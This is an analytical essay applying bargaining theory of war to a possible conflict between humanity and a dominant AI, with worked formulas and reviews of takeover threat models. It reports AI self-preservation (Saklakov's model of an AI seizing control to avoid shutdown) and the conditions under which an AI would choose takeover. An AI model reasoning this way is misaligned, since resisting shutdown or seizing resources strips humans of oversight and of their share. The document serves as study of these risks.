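# Whether bargaining theory protects humans when conflict costs a dominant AI almost nothing

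## The bargaining model of war and the case of a dominant AI

The bargaining model of war is a political science theory that treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, usually territory or control over some policy, and either could try to take it by force. Fighting kills people and wrecks property. Both sides would therefore do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would produce, and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave the theory its standard form. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) reports that, in widely used textbooks, the theory has since replaced the older view of war as a means to a gain that justified the losses.

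The theory matters to the debate about artificial intelligence because it seems to offer humans some protection that does not depend on an AI's goals. Much AI safety research deals with alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals agree with those of humans. If alignment fails, an AI may still have a reason to settle, since war would cost it something. A commenter on the forum post *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes this argument, citing Fearon, and expects AIs to compromise with humans rather than fight them, whatever the two sides value.

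The argument looks weakest against a dominant AI, which is where humans would need it most. A dominant AI is an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, that would almost surely win a conflict with humanity. A deal is attractive because it avoids the waste of fighting, but if such an AI would lose almost nothing by fighting, it would have almost no waste to avoid.

### Why rational sides should not fight

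Fearon argues that an explanation of a war has to identify what kept the two sides from making a deal instead, unless one side enjoys war for its own sake. Both governments know beforehand that war will cost them something. Even a government that expects to gain more from winning than the war will cost would therefore do better by getting the same terms without fighting. Its expected gain explains why it prefers war to leaving things as they are, but not why the two sides didn't reach a deal.

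Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. It is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

### The model

The two sides in the model are an AI and humanity. Let x be the AI's share of the disputed resources under a settlement, so humans get 1 − x. Let p be the probability that the AI wins a conflict, in which case it takes everything. Let a and h be the costs of conflict to the AI and to humans, as fractions of everything at stake.

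If the two sides fight, the AI can expect p − a and humans can expect 1 − p − h. The AI prefers a settlement to fighting when

x > p − a.

Humans prefer it when 1 − x > 1 − p − h, which rearranges to

x < p + h.

Both conditions hold for any x between p − a and p + h. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is a + h, the two sides' combined costs of war. A share must lie between 0 and 1, so the range stops at those limits. Fearon assumes both costs are positive, which ensures that the range is never empty.

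In an even contest, with p = 0.5 and a = h = 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each side. The AI will accept any share above 0.4, and humans will accept any division that leaves the AI with less than 0.6, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The most that humans could get without provoking a war is 0.6, or 1 − p + a in general.

Which deal in the range the two sides reach depends on how they bargain. In Fearon's simplest version, one side makes a demand, and the other can only accept it or fight. If neither side has secrets, the side making the demand asks for the most the other will accept. In the even contest, an AI making the demand would take 0.6 and leave humans 0.4, which is what war was worth to them. The AI would get the whole saving from peace, 0.2 of the prize.

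### What the result assumes

Fearon considers the assumptions easy to satisfy, at least for states. Both sides must recognize that there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither side may prefer risk, so each must like a sure half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. If a side dislikes risk, the bargaining range widens. Fearon notes that if both do, they prefer some deals to fighting even when fighting costs nothing.

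The costs a and h must be above zero and are measured relative to the stakes. Two states with little to gain from victory therefore have large costs even if neither expects much damage. The opposite case matters more for a dominant AI, whose cost a could be tiny either because humans can do it little harm or because the prize is so large that even serious harm is a small fraction of it.

The prize must also be divisible. Fearon thinks most prizes are, or that the parties can make them so with side payments or by drawing lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

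A model without this assumption gives a very different answer. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives an AI only two options. It can stay under human control, with a fixed chance at each step that humans shut it down permanently, or it can seize control, which always succeeds but has a one-time cost. Suppose the AI earns one unit of reward per step, values each step at 99% of the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 units, and seizing control is worth 99 units minus the one-time cost. The AI will seize control unless that cost is more than about 49 units. Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists once the AI loses nothing by confronting humans, because humans who foresee the attack will try to shut the AI down first.

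In Saklakov's model, the humans and the AI have nothing to divide, so they have no room for compromise. They would have some if humans could bind themselves never to use the off switch. Not seizing control would then be worth 100 units to the AI, more than it could get from a takeover even with a conflict cost of zero, because the step it spends on the takeover earns nothing. This peaceful outcome would consist of humans giving up control.

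### Why deals fail anyway

Fearon describes three ways rational sides can miss a deal that both prefer to war. First, each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and may bluff about them to get better terms, so neither can tell which offers the other would really refuse. Second, the sides may face a commitment problem, in which one would have an incentive to break the deal later and the other knows it. Third, the prize may be hard to divide, like the throne of Spain, though Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing.

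Some wars fit the list badly. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) examined the Iraq War and concluded that hidden information had mattered little, since the American and Iraqi governments had each deluded themselves. He also faulted the theory for ignoring what it costs a winner to govern the loser afterwards.

### Goldstein's application to AI

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applied the model to a conflict between AI and humanity. Goldstein considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with those of humans, and can anticipate what others will do and plan around it. Goldstein defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict over some goal, so the AIs need not form a state to fight one. They could be a swarm of identical AIs or a loose union of different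 ones.

Goldstein counts the cost of war a little differently from Fearon. War destroys a fraction d of the resources and the winner takes the rest, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. With even odds and 20% destroyed, war is again worth 0.4 to each side, and the AI's share under a settlement again lies between 0.4 and 0.6. (Goldstein's text gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d). That is the humans' value for war; the AI's share at that point is one minus it.)

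In the symbols above, this means a = pd and h = (1 − p)d. That assumption works for two evenly matched sides but poorly for a dominant AI, because h falls to zero as p approaches 1. The model then implies that a war humanity was certain to lose would cost it nothing beyond the prize. Fearon's version avoids the problem by giving each side a separate cost.

Goldstein argues that war could break out even if a bargaining range exists. Humans cannot reliably estimate an AI's odds in a war from its test scores, have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and have little insight into how AI systems reach their plans, so the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. They would also struggle to commit to a deal, since the AI's power would keep growing afterward. Goldstein concludes that the risk of war is significant even between rough equals.

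Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach a similar conclusion with a different game. They describe the present legal situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disable the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A company that owns a misaligned AI wants to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AI has strong reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs hold property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that each side would gain more from continued trade than it could win by force.

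### The anthill

Goldstein deliberately excludes a dominant AI from the analysis. Goldstein writes that systems much weaker than humans would pose little danger, while much stronger ones "would obliterate the interest of strategic models of conflict". Such models don't apply to people stepping on anthills, for example, because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power grows. The analysis therefore covers what Goldstein calls a wide "middle" of AI capabilities.

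Others limit the argument in about the same way. Salib and Goldstein write about moderately powerful AIs. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that they set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* discusses deals with an AI that could try to seize power but could not be sure of succeeding.

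Readers of a forum post that introduced *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* challenged this limit. One doubted that human-level power covers a wide range. If the range is narrow, AI could quickly pass through it into the case that Goldstein did not analyze. Another reader compared AI catastrophe to a tsunami rather than a rival, and said that ants trying to survive alongside humans would have bigger worries than how to bargain with them.

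Still, the anthill analogy is weaker than it seems. People do not bargain with ants partly because ants, unlike humans, cannot understand an offer. Fearon's proof also does not require the two sides to be close to equal in strength. Lake and Wan draw the opposite lesson from lopsided contests, asking why a side that will clearly lose would not capitulate at the outset and spare both sides the war. In their account, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war. On that reading, peace with a dominant AI should be easy to reach.

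The two positions are compatible. However strong the AI is, if its cost a is above zero, some division exists that both sides prefer to fighting. But the share that humans could hold under such a division shrinks as p approaches 1 and a approaches 0.

### What "peaceful settlement" can mean

In Lake and Wan's model, a peaceful settlement means only that neither side fights, so capitulation counts, as does any other division that neither side would fight to overturn.

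Fearon's model also has no survival condition. It assigns a share of zero the value zero, and the value rises smoothly from there, with no level below which a side ceases to exist. This matters little for states, since a country that gives up a province usually survives. Humans facing a dominant AI would be bargaining over land, food and energy, and a division within the bargaining range could leave them too little to survive.

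Humans could also survive on terms they would never have chosen. Mohseni distinguishes what a side would have if talks failed from what it had before the other side existed. Bargaining protects only the first, so an agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

The share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI depends on how productively they can use it. In the form Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, that share is 1/s of the total, or a tenth if resources become ten times as productive. Mohseni does not insist that the world before AI is the right standard, and anyone who cares about fairness might think a worthwhile share is much larger.

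Fearon observes that a declining state may start a war because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. Humans would have the same reason to fear peace with a dominant AI if every settlement the AI preferred to war left them too little to live on. Whether that would happen depends on how large the human share can be when p is close to 1 and a is close to 0.

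## How the range and the human share change as conflict gets cheaper

The most that humans could keep in a peaceful deal depends on their chance of winning a conflict and on what the conflict would cost the AI. Both are small if the AI is dominant. The cost of conflict to humans also widens the bargaining range, but only by adding deals that are worse for them.

### The largest human share

The bargaining range runs from p − a, the least the AI will accept, to the smaller of p + h and 1. At p − a, the AI is indifferent between accepting and fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that a side in that position accepts in a simple bargaining game.

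Humans do best at the bottom of this range, where the AI gets p − a and they get the rest:

1 − (p − a) = 1 − p + a.

The largest share humans can get is 1 − p + a, where 1 − p is their chance of winning a conflict and a is the most the AI would give up to avoid its own losses from one. If humans held out for more, the AI would do better by fighting, no matter how fair the demand was or who proposed it. An extra percentage point of either term raises the maximum equally. The humans' own losses from conflict, h, don't affect it.

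A strong AI that would win nine times in ten (p = 0.9), with a = 0.01 and h = 0.1, accepts any share of 0.89 or more. Humans would let it have everything rather than fight, so the human share lies between 0 and 0.11.

A dominant AI with p = 0.999 and a = 0.0001 accepts no share below 0.9989. With h still at 0.1, humans would accept an AI share of up to p + h = 1.099, but a share can't exceed 1, so the range stops there. The human share therefore lies between 0 and 0.0011, and the most humans can get is a hundredth of the most they could get from the strong AI.

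In both examples, ten elevenths of the largest human share comes from the humans' chance of winning. Bargaining theory adds only the remaining eleventh, which comes from the AI's wish to avoid the cost of war.

### Taking a to zero and p to one

If conflict costs the AI nothing but it might still lose, then a = 0 and the largest human share is 1 − p. An AI with a 90% chance of winning (p = 0.9) would concede up to 10%, because a certain 90% is worth as much to it as a 90% chance of getting everything.

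A cautious AI would concede somewhat more. Suppose it values a share x at √x, so that each extra unit of resources matters less to it than the last. A 90% chance of everything is then worth 0.9 to it, and so is a certain share of 0.81, so humans could hold up to 0.19 instead of 0.1. If p is 0.999, the same caution raises the largest human share from 0.001 to about 0.002. Fearon is right that two sides that dislike risk have deals to make even when war is free, but the benefit to humans shrinks along with their chance of winning. At p = 1 there is no gamble left for the AI to dislike. (An AI with satiable preferences, which gain nothing from resources beyond some amount, could concede far more than this.)

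If instead the AI is certain to win but conflict still costs it something, then p = 1 and the largest human share is a. Mohseni reaches the same limit with a model that doesn't include a probability of victory. In that model, if talks fail, the AI loses some of the output it could have produced with all the resources. Once the AI neither needs human work nor cares about humans, it will leave them a share only if the share is smaller than that loss.

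Mohseni concludes that humans would be better off than before AI only if the share they need for that is smaller than the AI's cost of conflict. In the earlier example, that share is a tenth, so conflict would have to cost the AI more than a tenth of everything it could produce.

When p = 1 and a = 0, the AI accepts nothing less than x = 1, so the range shrinks to that single point. Humans would still rather hand over everything than fight, because that avoids the loss h, but the AI is indifferent between the two.

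If war costs the AI nothing and the AI is certain to win (p = 1), no settlement is left that both sides strictly prefer to war. Fearon's proof takes a positive amount smaller than either side's costs and shows that both sides prefer any division within that distance of p to fighting. If the AI's cost is zero, no such amount exists. A range can still remain when p is below 1, because human losses (h) make any AI share above p and below p + h better for both sides than war. At p = 1 that range is empty, since the AI's share cannot exceed 1.

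Mohseni treats this case as one with no agreement, so humans get whatever they are left with after talks fail. But an AI that is exactly indifferent could choose either peace or war. It would prefer peace if fighting involved even the slightest loss, and war if leaving humans in place did.

### What the humans' own losses do

Suppose an AI is evenly matched with humans and would lose little by fighting (p = 0.5, a = 0.01). If humans would lose 0.1 by fighting, their share lies between 0.4 and 0.51. Raising their loss to 0.4 lowers the bottom of that range to 0.1 and leaves the top at 0.51. The range becomes almost four times as wide, and every added deal gives humans less than 0.4.

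Once h reaches 1 − p, humans would sooner give up everything than fight, and no worse deals remain to be added. Against the dominant AI, this happens when conflict would cost them just a thousandth of everything at stake. With h = 0.1 they expect −0.099 from a conflict, so the model counts surrendering everything as a gain of 0.099. (It takes for granted that they would survive the surrender.)

A bargaining range is therefore weak evidence that humans are protected. Game Theory 101's *Crisis Bargaining*, an online lesson on the model, stresses that settlements both sides prefer to fighting exist even when one side has all the bargaining power. This is still true with a dominant AI, but those settlements include total surrender by humans.

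The same arithmetic applies to the argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that negotiation relies on a balance of power. According to the paper, agreements generally work because both sides gain enough from them. A predator would starve if it hunted its prey to extinction, but AI may be more like an invasive species, since developers design it to do what humans do now.

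In the bargaining model, peace with a dominant AI still produces a large combined saving, a + h, of 0.1001, compared with 0.11 for the strong AI. But the dominant AI already expects 0.9989 from fighting and cannot get more than 1, so it can gain at most 0.0011 from peace. Nearly all the benefit goes to humans, who have no way to transfer it to the AI as resources. The paper's claim should therefore be corrected slightly to say that there is plenty to gain from peace, but the side that decides whether to fight gets almost none of it.

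### What humans hold today

Humans now control nearly all of the resources that they and a future AI might dispute, but this gives them no extra claim in the model.

Powell's version includes the status quo as q, the share the AI already holds. The AI would rather fight than leave things as they are whenever q is less than p − a, which is 99.89% for the dominant AI in the example. If it held 1% today, humans would have to give up almost everything they have, and the model predicts that they would.

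Powell points out that any model in which fully informed sides never fight also predicts that a country content with the status quo will always concede enough to a discontented rival to avoid war, however much that takes. The rival would expect to get just as much by fighting, and fighting would destroy some of the prize.

Powell thinks this gives a strange account of the 1930s. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, but became less willing to satisfy his aims as it grew more certain of them. By the last days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way to accommodate a demand for land in the east. Powell explains cases like this by the difficulty of holding a rival to a deal. Humans asked to hand over 99% of what they own might reasonably worry that they couldn't hold the AI to a deal either.

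### Who gets the surplus

The bargaining range contains many deals, from total surrender to the largest human share. Predicting which one the two sides would reach requires a theory of how they divide the surplus, a + h, that they save by not fighting.

In Fearon's simplest version, the side making the demand gets the whole surplus. The demand can be a fait accompli, which the other side must accept or go to war to reverse. This seems a natural way to picture a dominant AI, which might take over land or power plants without negotiating. If it knew what conflict would cost humans, it would take p + h, or everything if p + h is 1 or more. Humans would get nothing from either the strong AI or the dominant one.

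Powell lets the threatened side make the offer instead. That side offers its rival exactly what war is worth to the rival and keeps the entire gain from avoiding war. Humans in this position would get their largest share, 0.11 from the strong AI and 0.0011 from the dominant one. But this only works if the AI must take the offer or fight. It is hard to see what would stop a dominant AI from refusing and making its own demand.

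The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, lies between these extremes. It picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here the AI's gain is x − (p − a) and the humans' gain is (p + h) − x, so the solution maximizes

(x − p + a)(p + h − x).

The two gains always add up to a + h. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each side gains half the surplus. This gives

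x = p + (h − a)/2,

up to a maximum of 1. The strong AI gets 0.945 and leaves humans 0.055. For the dominant AI the formula gives 1.049, which is more than there is, so the AI takes everything.

Here, each percentage point of damage that conflict would do to humans (h) lowers their share of the total by half a percentage point, until they have nothing at h = a + 2(1 − p). Against the strong AI, this threshold is 0.21, so shelters or food reserves that made a conflict less damaging would get humans a better deal. Against the dominant AI, it is 0.0021, so halving the damage from 0.1 to 0.05 would make no difference. Humans would have to eliminate about 98% of it before they gained anything.

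Rasmusen (2020) notes two justifications for splitting the surplus equally. Nash's starts from axioms about what a solution should look like, and the other comes from a bargaining model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. In Rasmusen's own model, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness raises the risk that talks break down. Equally cautious players split the surplus evenly, but a more cautious player gets less. A dominant AI would lose very little if talks broke down, while humans might lose everything, so humans would probably be the more cautious side.

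Mohseni allows for unequal bargaining power by giving one side's gain more weight in the product. Applied to the model here, if the AI has a fraction w of the bargaining power, then its share is

x = p − a + w(a + h),

again up to a maximum of 1. With w = 0 humans get the largest human share, and with w = 1 they get only what war was worth to them, or nothing if war was worth less than nothing. Mohseni uses bargaining power to cover advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit, and assumes that they grow as AI becomes more capable. In Mohseni's model too, the human share never rises when conflict becomes more costly for humans, and this holds even if humans value the first resources they get more than later ones.

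All of these solutions assume that the AI knows h. If it did not, it might demand less in case humans refused and fought, but a dominant AI has little reason to do so. Suppose it can demand either everything or 0.9995, which it is sure humans would accept. Demanding everything gets it an extra 0.0005 if humans agree. If they refuse, it fights and expects 0.9989, which is 0.0006 less than the safe demand. It should therefore demand everything unless it thinks the chance of refusal is above about 45%. Humans would refuse only if conflict cost them less than a thousandth of everything at stake.

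Under the general rule in Fearon's appendix, the AI demands everything if, once values of h below 1 − p are set aside, the probability density it assigns to h at 1 − p is no more than 1 divided by the largest human share. That limit is about 9 for the strong AI and about 909 for the dominant one, so a dominant AI will demand everything under a much wider range of beliefs.

Shared norms of fairness might lead to other divisions. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* compares three rules for settling a dispute between two countries: splitting the surplus, equal sacrifice and Nash bargaining. The rules differ in how they use what each country would get from war. Humans might get more than under the Nash solution if a rule gave less weight to what each side would get from war. But an AI that could do better by fighting would have no selfish reason to follow the rule, so no norm could raise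 the human share above 1 − p + a unless the AI valued the norm for its own sake.

### When war destroys part of the prize

Powell's model, which Goldstein borrowed, gives a much more hopeful answer, because the cost of war is a fraction d of the prize rather than a separate cost to each side. The AI accepts any x of at least p(1 − d), which is what it expects from a war. Humans accept any x that leaves them at least (1 − p)(1 − d), so the range is

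p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The bargaining range has width d, whatever each side's odds of winning. The largest human share in that range is 1 − p(1 − d), which approaches d as the AI becomes certain to win.

With p = 0.999 and d = 0.2, the AI's share lies between 0.7992 and 0.9992. Humans could get up to about 0.2, nearly two hundred times as much as in the example with separate costs.

The table compares the two versions. The separate costs are a = h = 0.1 in the even contest, and the strong and dominant AI cases use the costs given earlier. In Powell's version, d is 0.2 throughout.

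| AI's chance of winning | How war is costly | Human share if the AI makes the demand | Human share if they split the surplus equally | Largest human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Either version | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | Separate costs | 0 | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | Part of the prize destroyed | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.999 | Separate costs | 0 | 0 | 0.0011 |
| 0.999 | Part of the prize destroyed | 0.0008 | 0.1008 | 0.2008 |

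The two versions give the same results when the contest is even but differ when the AI is dominant. In that case, splitting the surplus from avoiding conflict equally leaves humans a tenth of the total in Powell's version and nothing in the version with separate costs. Humans end up with almost nothing in both versions only when the AI makes the demand.

The formula 1 − p + a holds in both versions, but they differ in how a changes as the AI gets stronger. In the examples with separate costs, a falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. In Powell's version, a equals pd, so it rises from 0.1 to almost 0.2. The winner bears the damage to the prize, so an AI that is almost certain to win expects to bear nearly all of it.

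A real conflict could be costly in both ways. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and also costs the AI an amount c of its own, then the largest human share is

1 − p + pd + c.

For p = 0.999 and c = 0.0001, this share is about 0.2 if war destroys a fifth of the prize, and about 0.002 if it destroys a thousandth. In Powell's version, the destruction therefore protects humans, and how well it does so depends on how much of what the AI wants a conflict would destroy.

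A long war fought around power plants, chip factories and data centers would fit Powell's version best, because the AI would want to use these afterwards but could not win without damaging them or giving humans time to damage them. A quick takeover would fit separate costs better. The AI would spend some effort and perhaps lose some machines, but it would get the prize mostly intact, while humans could suffer enormous losses.

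Powell's d also applies equally to both sides. This is reasonable for two countries fighting over a province, since both want its farms and cities intact, but an AI and humans may value different things. Goldstein points out that biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on AI systems. An AI could use them to kill people and leave the machinery running, which would be a catastrophe for humans but might destroy almost nothing the AI wanted. Only the damage the AI cares about affects the largest human share.

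We also have no reason to expect d to stay at 0.2 while p rises from 0.5 to 0.999. The abilities that make an AI more likely to win, such as better planning or faster action, would probably also let it win with less damage. Goldstein set dominant AIs aside for much the same reason. If d fell to zero as p approached 1, and the AI had no other costs, Powell's range would shrink to the same single point, x = 1. Humans would have a claim to a fifth of everything only if the AI were certain to win but couldn't do so without destroying a fifth of what it was fighting for.

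## Whether the cost of conflict is small compared with the prize

The AI's cost of conflict, a, is measured as a fraction of the prize's value, so it depends on the size of the prize as well as the damage. Suppose a war would destroy $10 trillion worth of the AI's machines. If the disputed resources were worth $100 trillion, a would be 0.1. If they were worth a million trillion dollars, a would be 0.00001, even though the war would do the same damage.

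A low cost of conflict doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to fight, since the AI may also have little to gain. Because it keeps what it already has if it does nothing, it gains by fighting only if humans hold a share larger than 1 − p + a, which was 0.11% for the dominant AI in the earlier example. That AI would gain by attacking if humans held 1% of everything, but would lose slightly if they held 0.1%.

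### Why an easy takeover might not be worthwhile

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that taking over the world could be easy for an AI and still be a bad choice. A rational AI would compare a takeover with the best it could do by working, trading and compromising under a system of law. In the future Barnett describes, AIs sell their work and become vastly richer than humans without breaking any laws, while humans live on their capital and on transfers such as pensions. Humans would then be easy to defeat, but the AIs would also have less to gain from a takeover, because humans would own relatively little worth taking and would be no more of a threat than a minimum-wage worker is to a billionaire.

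This is possible in the model. Suppose the AI is certain to win, humans hold 1% of everything, and the AI's cost of fighting, a, is 0.5% of everything. Fighting would give the AI a net gain of 0.5%. If the human share later fell to 0.1% while a fell only to 0.2%, the AI would lose 0.1% by fighting, so humans would be safer after becoming weaker. But if a fell to 0.05%, the AI would still gain by attacking. Barnett is right that the prize and the cost can shrink together, but humans are safe only if the prize ends up smaller than the cost.

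Any chance of defeat helps Barnett's case, because a rich AI has more to lose. In the model, the loser forfeits everything. An AI that held 99.9% of all resources and had one chance in a thousand of losing them would gain nothing on average by fighting for the last 0.1%, even if the war itself used up no resources. An AI that could attack without risking its own property would not have this reason to hold back.

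Barnett also expects AIs to protect property rights because they rely on those rights too. He argues that today's AIs will become obsolete and wouldn't want newer ones to learn that the strong may rob the weak. This argument requires several AIs that could threaten one another, because a single dominant AI, or a group that acted as one, would have no other owners to fear.

Barnett makes an exception for an AI with extreme power, far more than the rest of the world combined, including other AIs. He is optimistic mainly because he doubts such an AI will appear while humans are still in charge. Wealth, military power and company revenue are all unequally distributed, but one party rarely has more than 80% of the total. He has put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%, and thinks it could be much higher in the very long run.

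### The resources of space

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the waste of a war matters only relative to what the winner gets. Some AIs might be able to build Dyson spheres, which are swarms of collectors around a star that capture most of its energy. To such an AI, the waste of a war on Earth could be negligible, and it might not mind spending fifty years rebuilding.

Earth receives about one two-billionth of the sun's light. If the prize were the sun's whole output, and a war deprived the AI of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, the AI's cost of conflict as a fraction of the prize (a) would be only about 0.0000000005.

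However, the same division shrinks what humans hold. If they kept Earth and left the AI everything else in the solar system, their share would also be about a two-billionth. An AI that was certain to win would then gain from a war for Earth if Earth was worth more to it than the war would cost, regardless of the solar system's size.

Byrnes's reply is much stronger if humans claim part of space or can keep the AI from reaching it. If humans insisted on 1% of the sun's output, which is about 20 million times what Earth receives, the AI would lose more by conceding it than from any amount of damage to Earth. The reply also works if humans could later threaten what the AI had in space, for example by building rival AIs. Byrnes mentions that possibility as a standard objection to the claim that weak humans pose no threat.

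Barnett's argument therefore applies to humans who keep to what they already have, but even they might not be safe. If conquering Earth would cost the AI a hundredth of Earth's value to it, humans could hold at most a hundredth of Earth. They could keep all of it only if the war would cost the AI at least as much as Earth was worth to it.

If the AI might lose a war with humans, the resources of space could give it a reason not to fight. By fighting, an AI with a 99.9% chance of winning would give up, on average, a thousandth of the sun's output, which is about two million times what Earth receives. It would do far better to leave Earth alone. But this holds only if an AI defeated on Earth would also lose its access to space. Once it had machines beyond human reach, it could lose a war on Earth and still keep the resources of space.

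How much the AI would lose from a fifty-year delay depends on how patient it is. If it valued each year 1% less than the one before, it would lose about 40% of the prize's value. If it valued each year only 0.001% less, it would lose about 0.05%. The loss is therefore a rounding error, as Byrnes calls it, only if the AI cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present.

AI developers might not produce an AI that cares about the whole future. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that classic arguments for AI risk often assume that AIs will have such long-term concerns. Developers have good reason to build AIs that pursue goals over a year or so, such as making a company profitable, but Carlsmith thinks this alone does little to show that the AIs would care about what happens over billions of years.

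### Takeover and the best peaceful alternative

Carlsmith's framework includes several considerations that the bargaining model combines or leaves out. An AI compares its favorite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without trying to take over. Carlsmith assumes that it does so by weighing values and probabilities in roughly the usual way. In symbols, the AI attempts a takeover if

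p(V − I) + (1 − p)F > N.

Here V is the value to the AI of the world it would control if it succeeded, and I is how much it would dislike what it had to do to succeed. F is the value it places on trying and failing, and N is the value of the best peaceful alternative. The bargaining model is the case where V = 1, F = 0, N = x (the AI's share), and a = pI.

Failure could be worse for the AI than ending up with nothing. Suppose F were −9, on a scale where controlling everything is worth 1. With p = 0.999 and no other costs, a takeover attempt would be worth 0.99, so humans could hold up to 1% before the AI gained by attacking, compared with 0.1% if failure were worth 0. But if p rose to 0.99999, their limit would fall to 0.01%. The AI's dread of failure multiplies the protection that humans get from their chance of winning, but that chance is very small against a dominant AI.

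The value of the prize, V, could also be lower than it first appears. Carlsmith compares a peaceful, flourishing kingdom with one that an invader can take only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Someone who would gladly rule the first might not want the second. In Powell's model, this destruction is the cost of war.

The AI's inhibitions, I, are unusual among the costs of conflict because they don't depend on what humans can do to it. If an AI's dislike of killing people made I equal to 0.2, it would concede up to a fifth of everything rather than win by killing, even if it were certain to win. But an AI with many ways to take over could look for one it didn't mind. A rule against killing would not deter it from a bloodless takeover, and it might find a way to kill that its own definition of killing didn't cover.

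In a later essay, Carlsmith applies this reasoning to an AI that could take over easily in many different ways. Such an AI has little risk of failing and can probably find a way to take over that is compatible with its inhibitions. It would then choose to take over if it even slightly preferred having done so to its best alternative. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have this much power if AI progress were very fast. But he thinks humans may be able to prevent this, partly with help from somewhat weaker AIs that would already exist.

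When p is 1 and I is 0, the condition for takeover is V > N. An AI that always wants more resources will meet this condition whenever humans hold anything. Humans can keep a share only if the AI sees some risk in fighting or gains nothing from having more.

### An AI that dislikes risk

*Agenda* (2026), a proposal to build the institutions needed for trade with partly misaligned AIs, illustrates the role of risk with two imagined offers. In the first, an AI with a 20% chance of taking over the world offers to stay peaceful in return for 20% of everything. The developers then reveal defenses it didn't know about, and its chance and its share both fall to 5%. In the second, a much stronger AI with a 99.9% chance asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe and leaves humans 0.1%, because it would rather not risk losing.

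*Agenda* says the second deal would be far better for humans than a fight they would almost certainly lose, but acknowledges that needing it would mean alignment had already failed catastrophically. In the bargaining model, humans could get at most 0.1% if war cost the AI nothing and it cared only about its average share. Such an AI would be indifferent between the deal and war. If it prefers the deal, then either war costs it something or it dislikes risk, and humans could ask for slightly more.

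Humans could not ask for much more unless the AI was extraordinarily cautious. If the AI values a share x of all resources at the square root of x, as described earlier, the human share rises only to about 0.2%. If it values x at the tenth root of x, so that a thousandth of all resources is worth about half as much to it as everything, it will concede about 1%. It would concede 10% only if it valued x at roughly the 105th root of x.

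Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have a different kind of caution, called constant absolute risk aversion. An AI with this attitude values wealth of w dollars at

1 − e^(−αw),

where α sets how cautious it is. This value can never exceed 1, however large w becomes. With α = 0.01, the AI is already 99.9% of the way to the maximum at about $690, so the rest of the universe can add very little.

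Forethought considers such an AI with a 50% chance of successful rebellion. If it cared only about its average wealth, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe. With α = 0.01, about $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI ten thousand times less cautious would want about $3.94 million, which Forethought thinks humans might still be able to afford if the AI did valuable work.

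Surprisingly, the same formula implies that humans facing a dominant AI could keep nearly everything, rather than a fraction of a percent, if payment were certain. An AI with a 99.9% chance of winning would accept about $690, and one with a 99.9999999% chance would accept only about $2,070.

But payment is not certain. For this AI, almost any amount of wealth is worth about the same as any other, so it chooses whichever option is more likely to give it some. With a 99.9% chance of winning, it would accept about $700 if it was 99.99% sure of being paid. If it was only 99.8% sure, no offer would be enough, not even the whole universe. Forethought says that its proposal would fail for this reason against AIs nearly certain to win, and recommends making deals with AIs before they become that powerful.

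Developers also have to be able to produce this caution. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to do so by training four open language models to behave as if they had been given a written description of a cautious character. The target was α = 0.01, at which an agent takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The test questions offered a choice between a likely, moderate payoff, which stood for cooperating with humans, and a less likely but much larger one, which stood for rebelling.

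The training made the models substantially more cautious, although unevenly. When the form of the questions changed, the best versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original questions. For two Gemma models, direct training worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down every favorable gamble that was close to break-even. The new attitude to risk carried over well to choices about computing time in the Gemma models, but less well to choices about human lives or another person's money.

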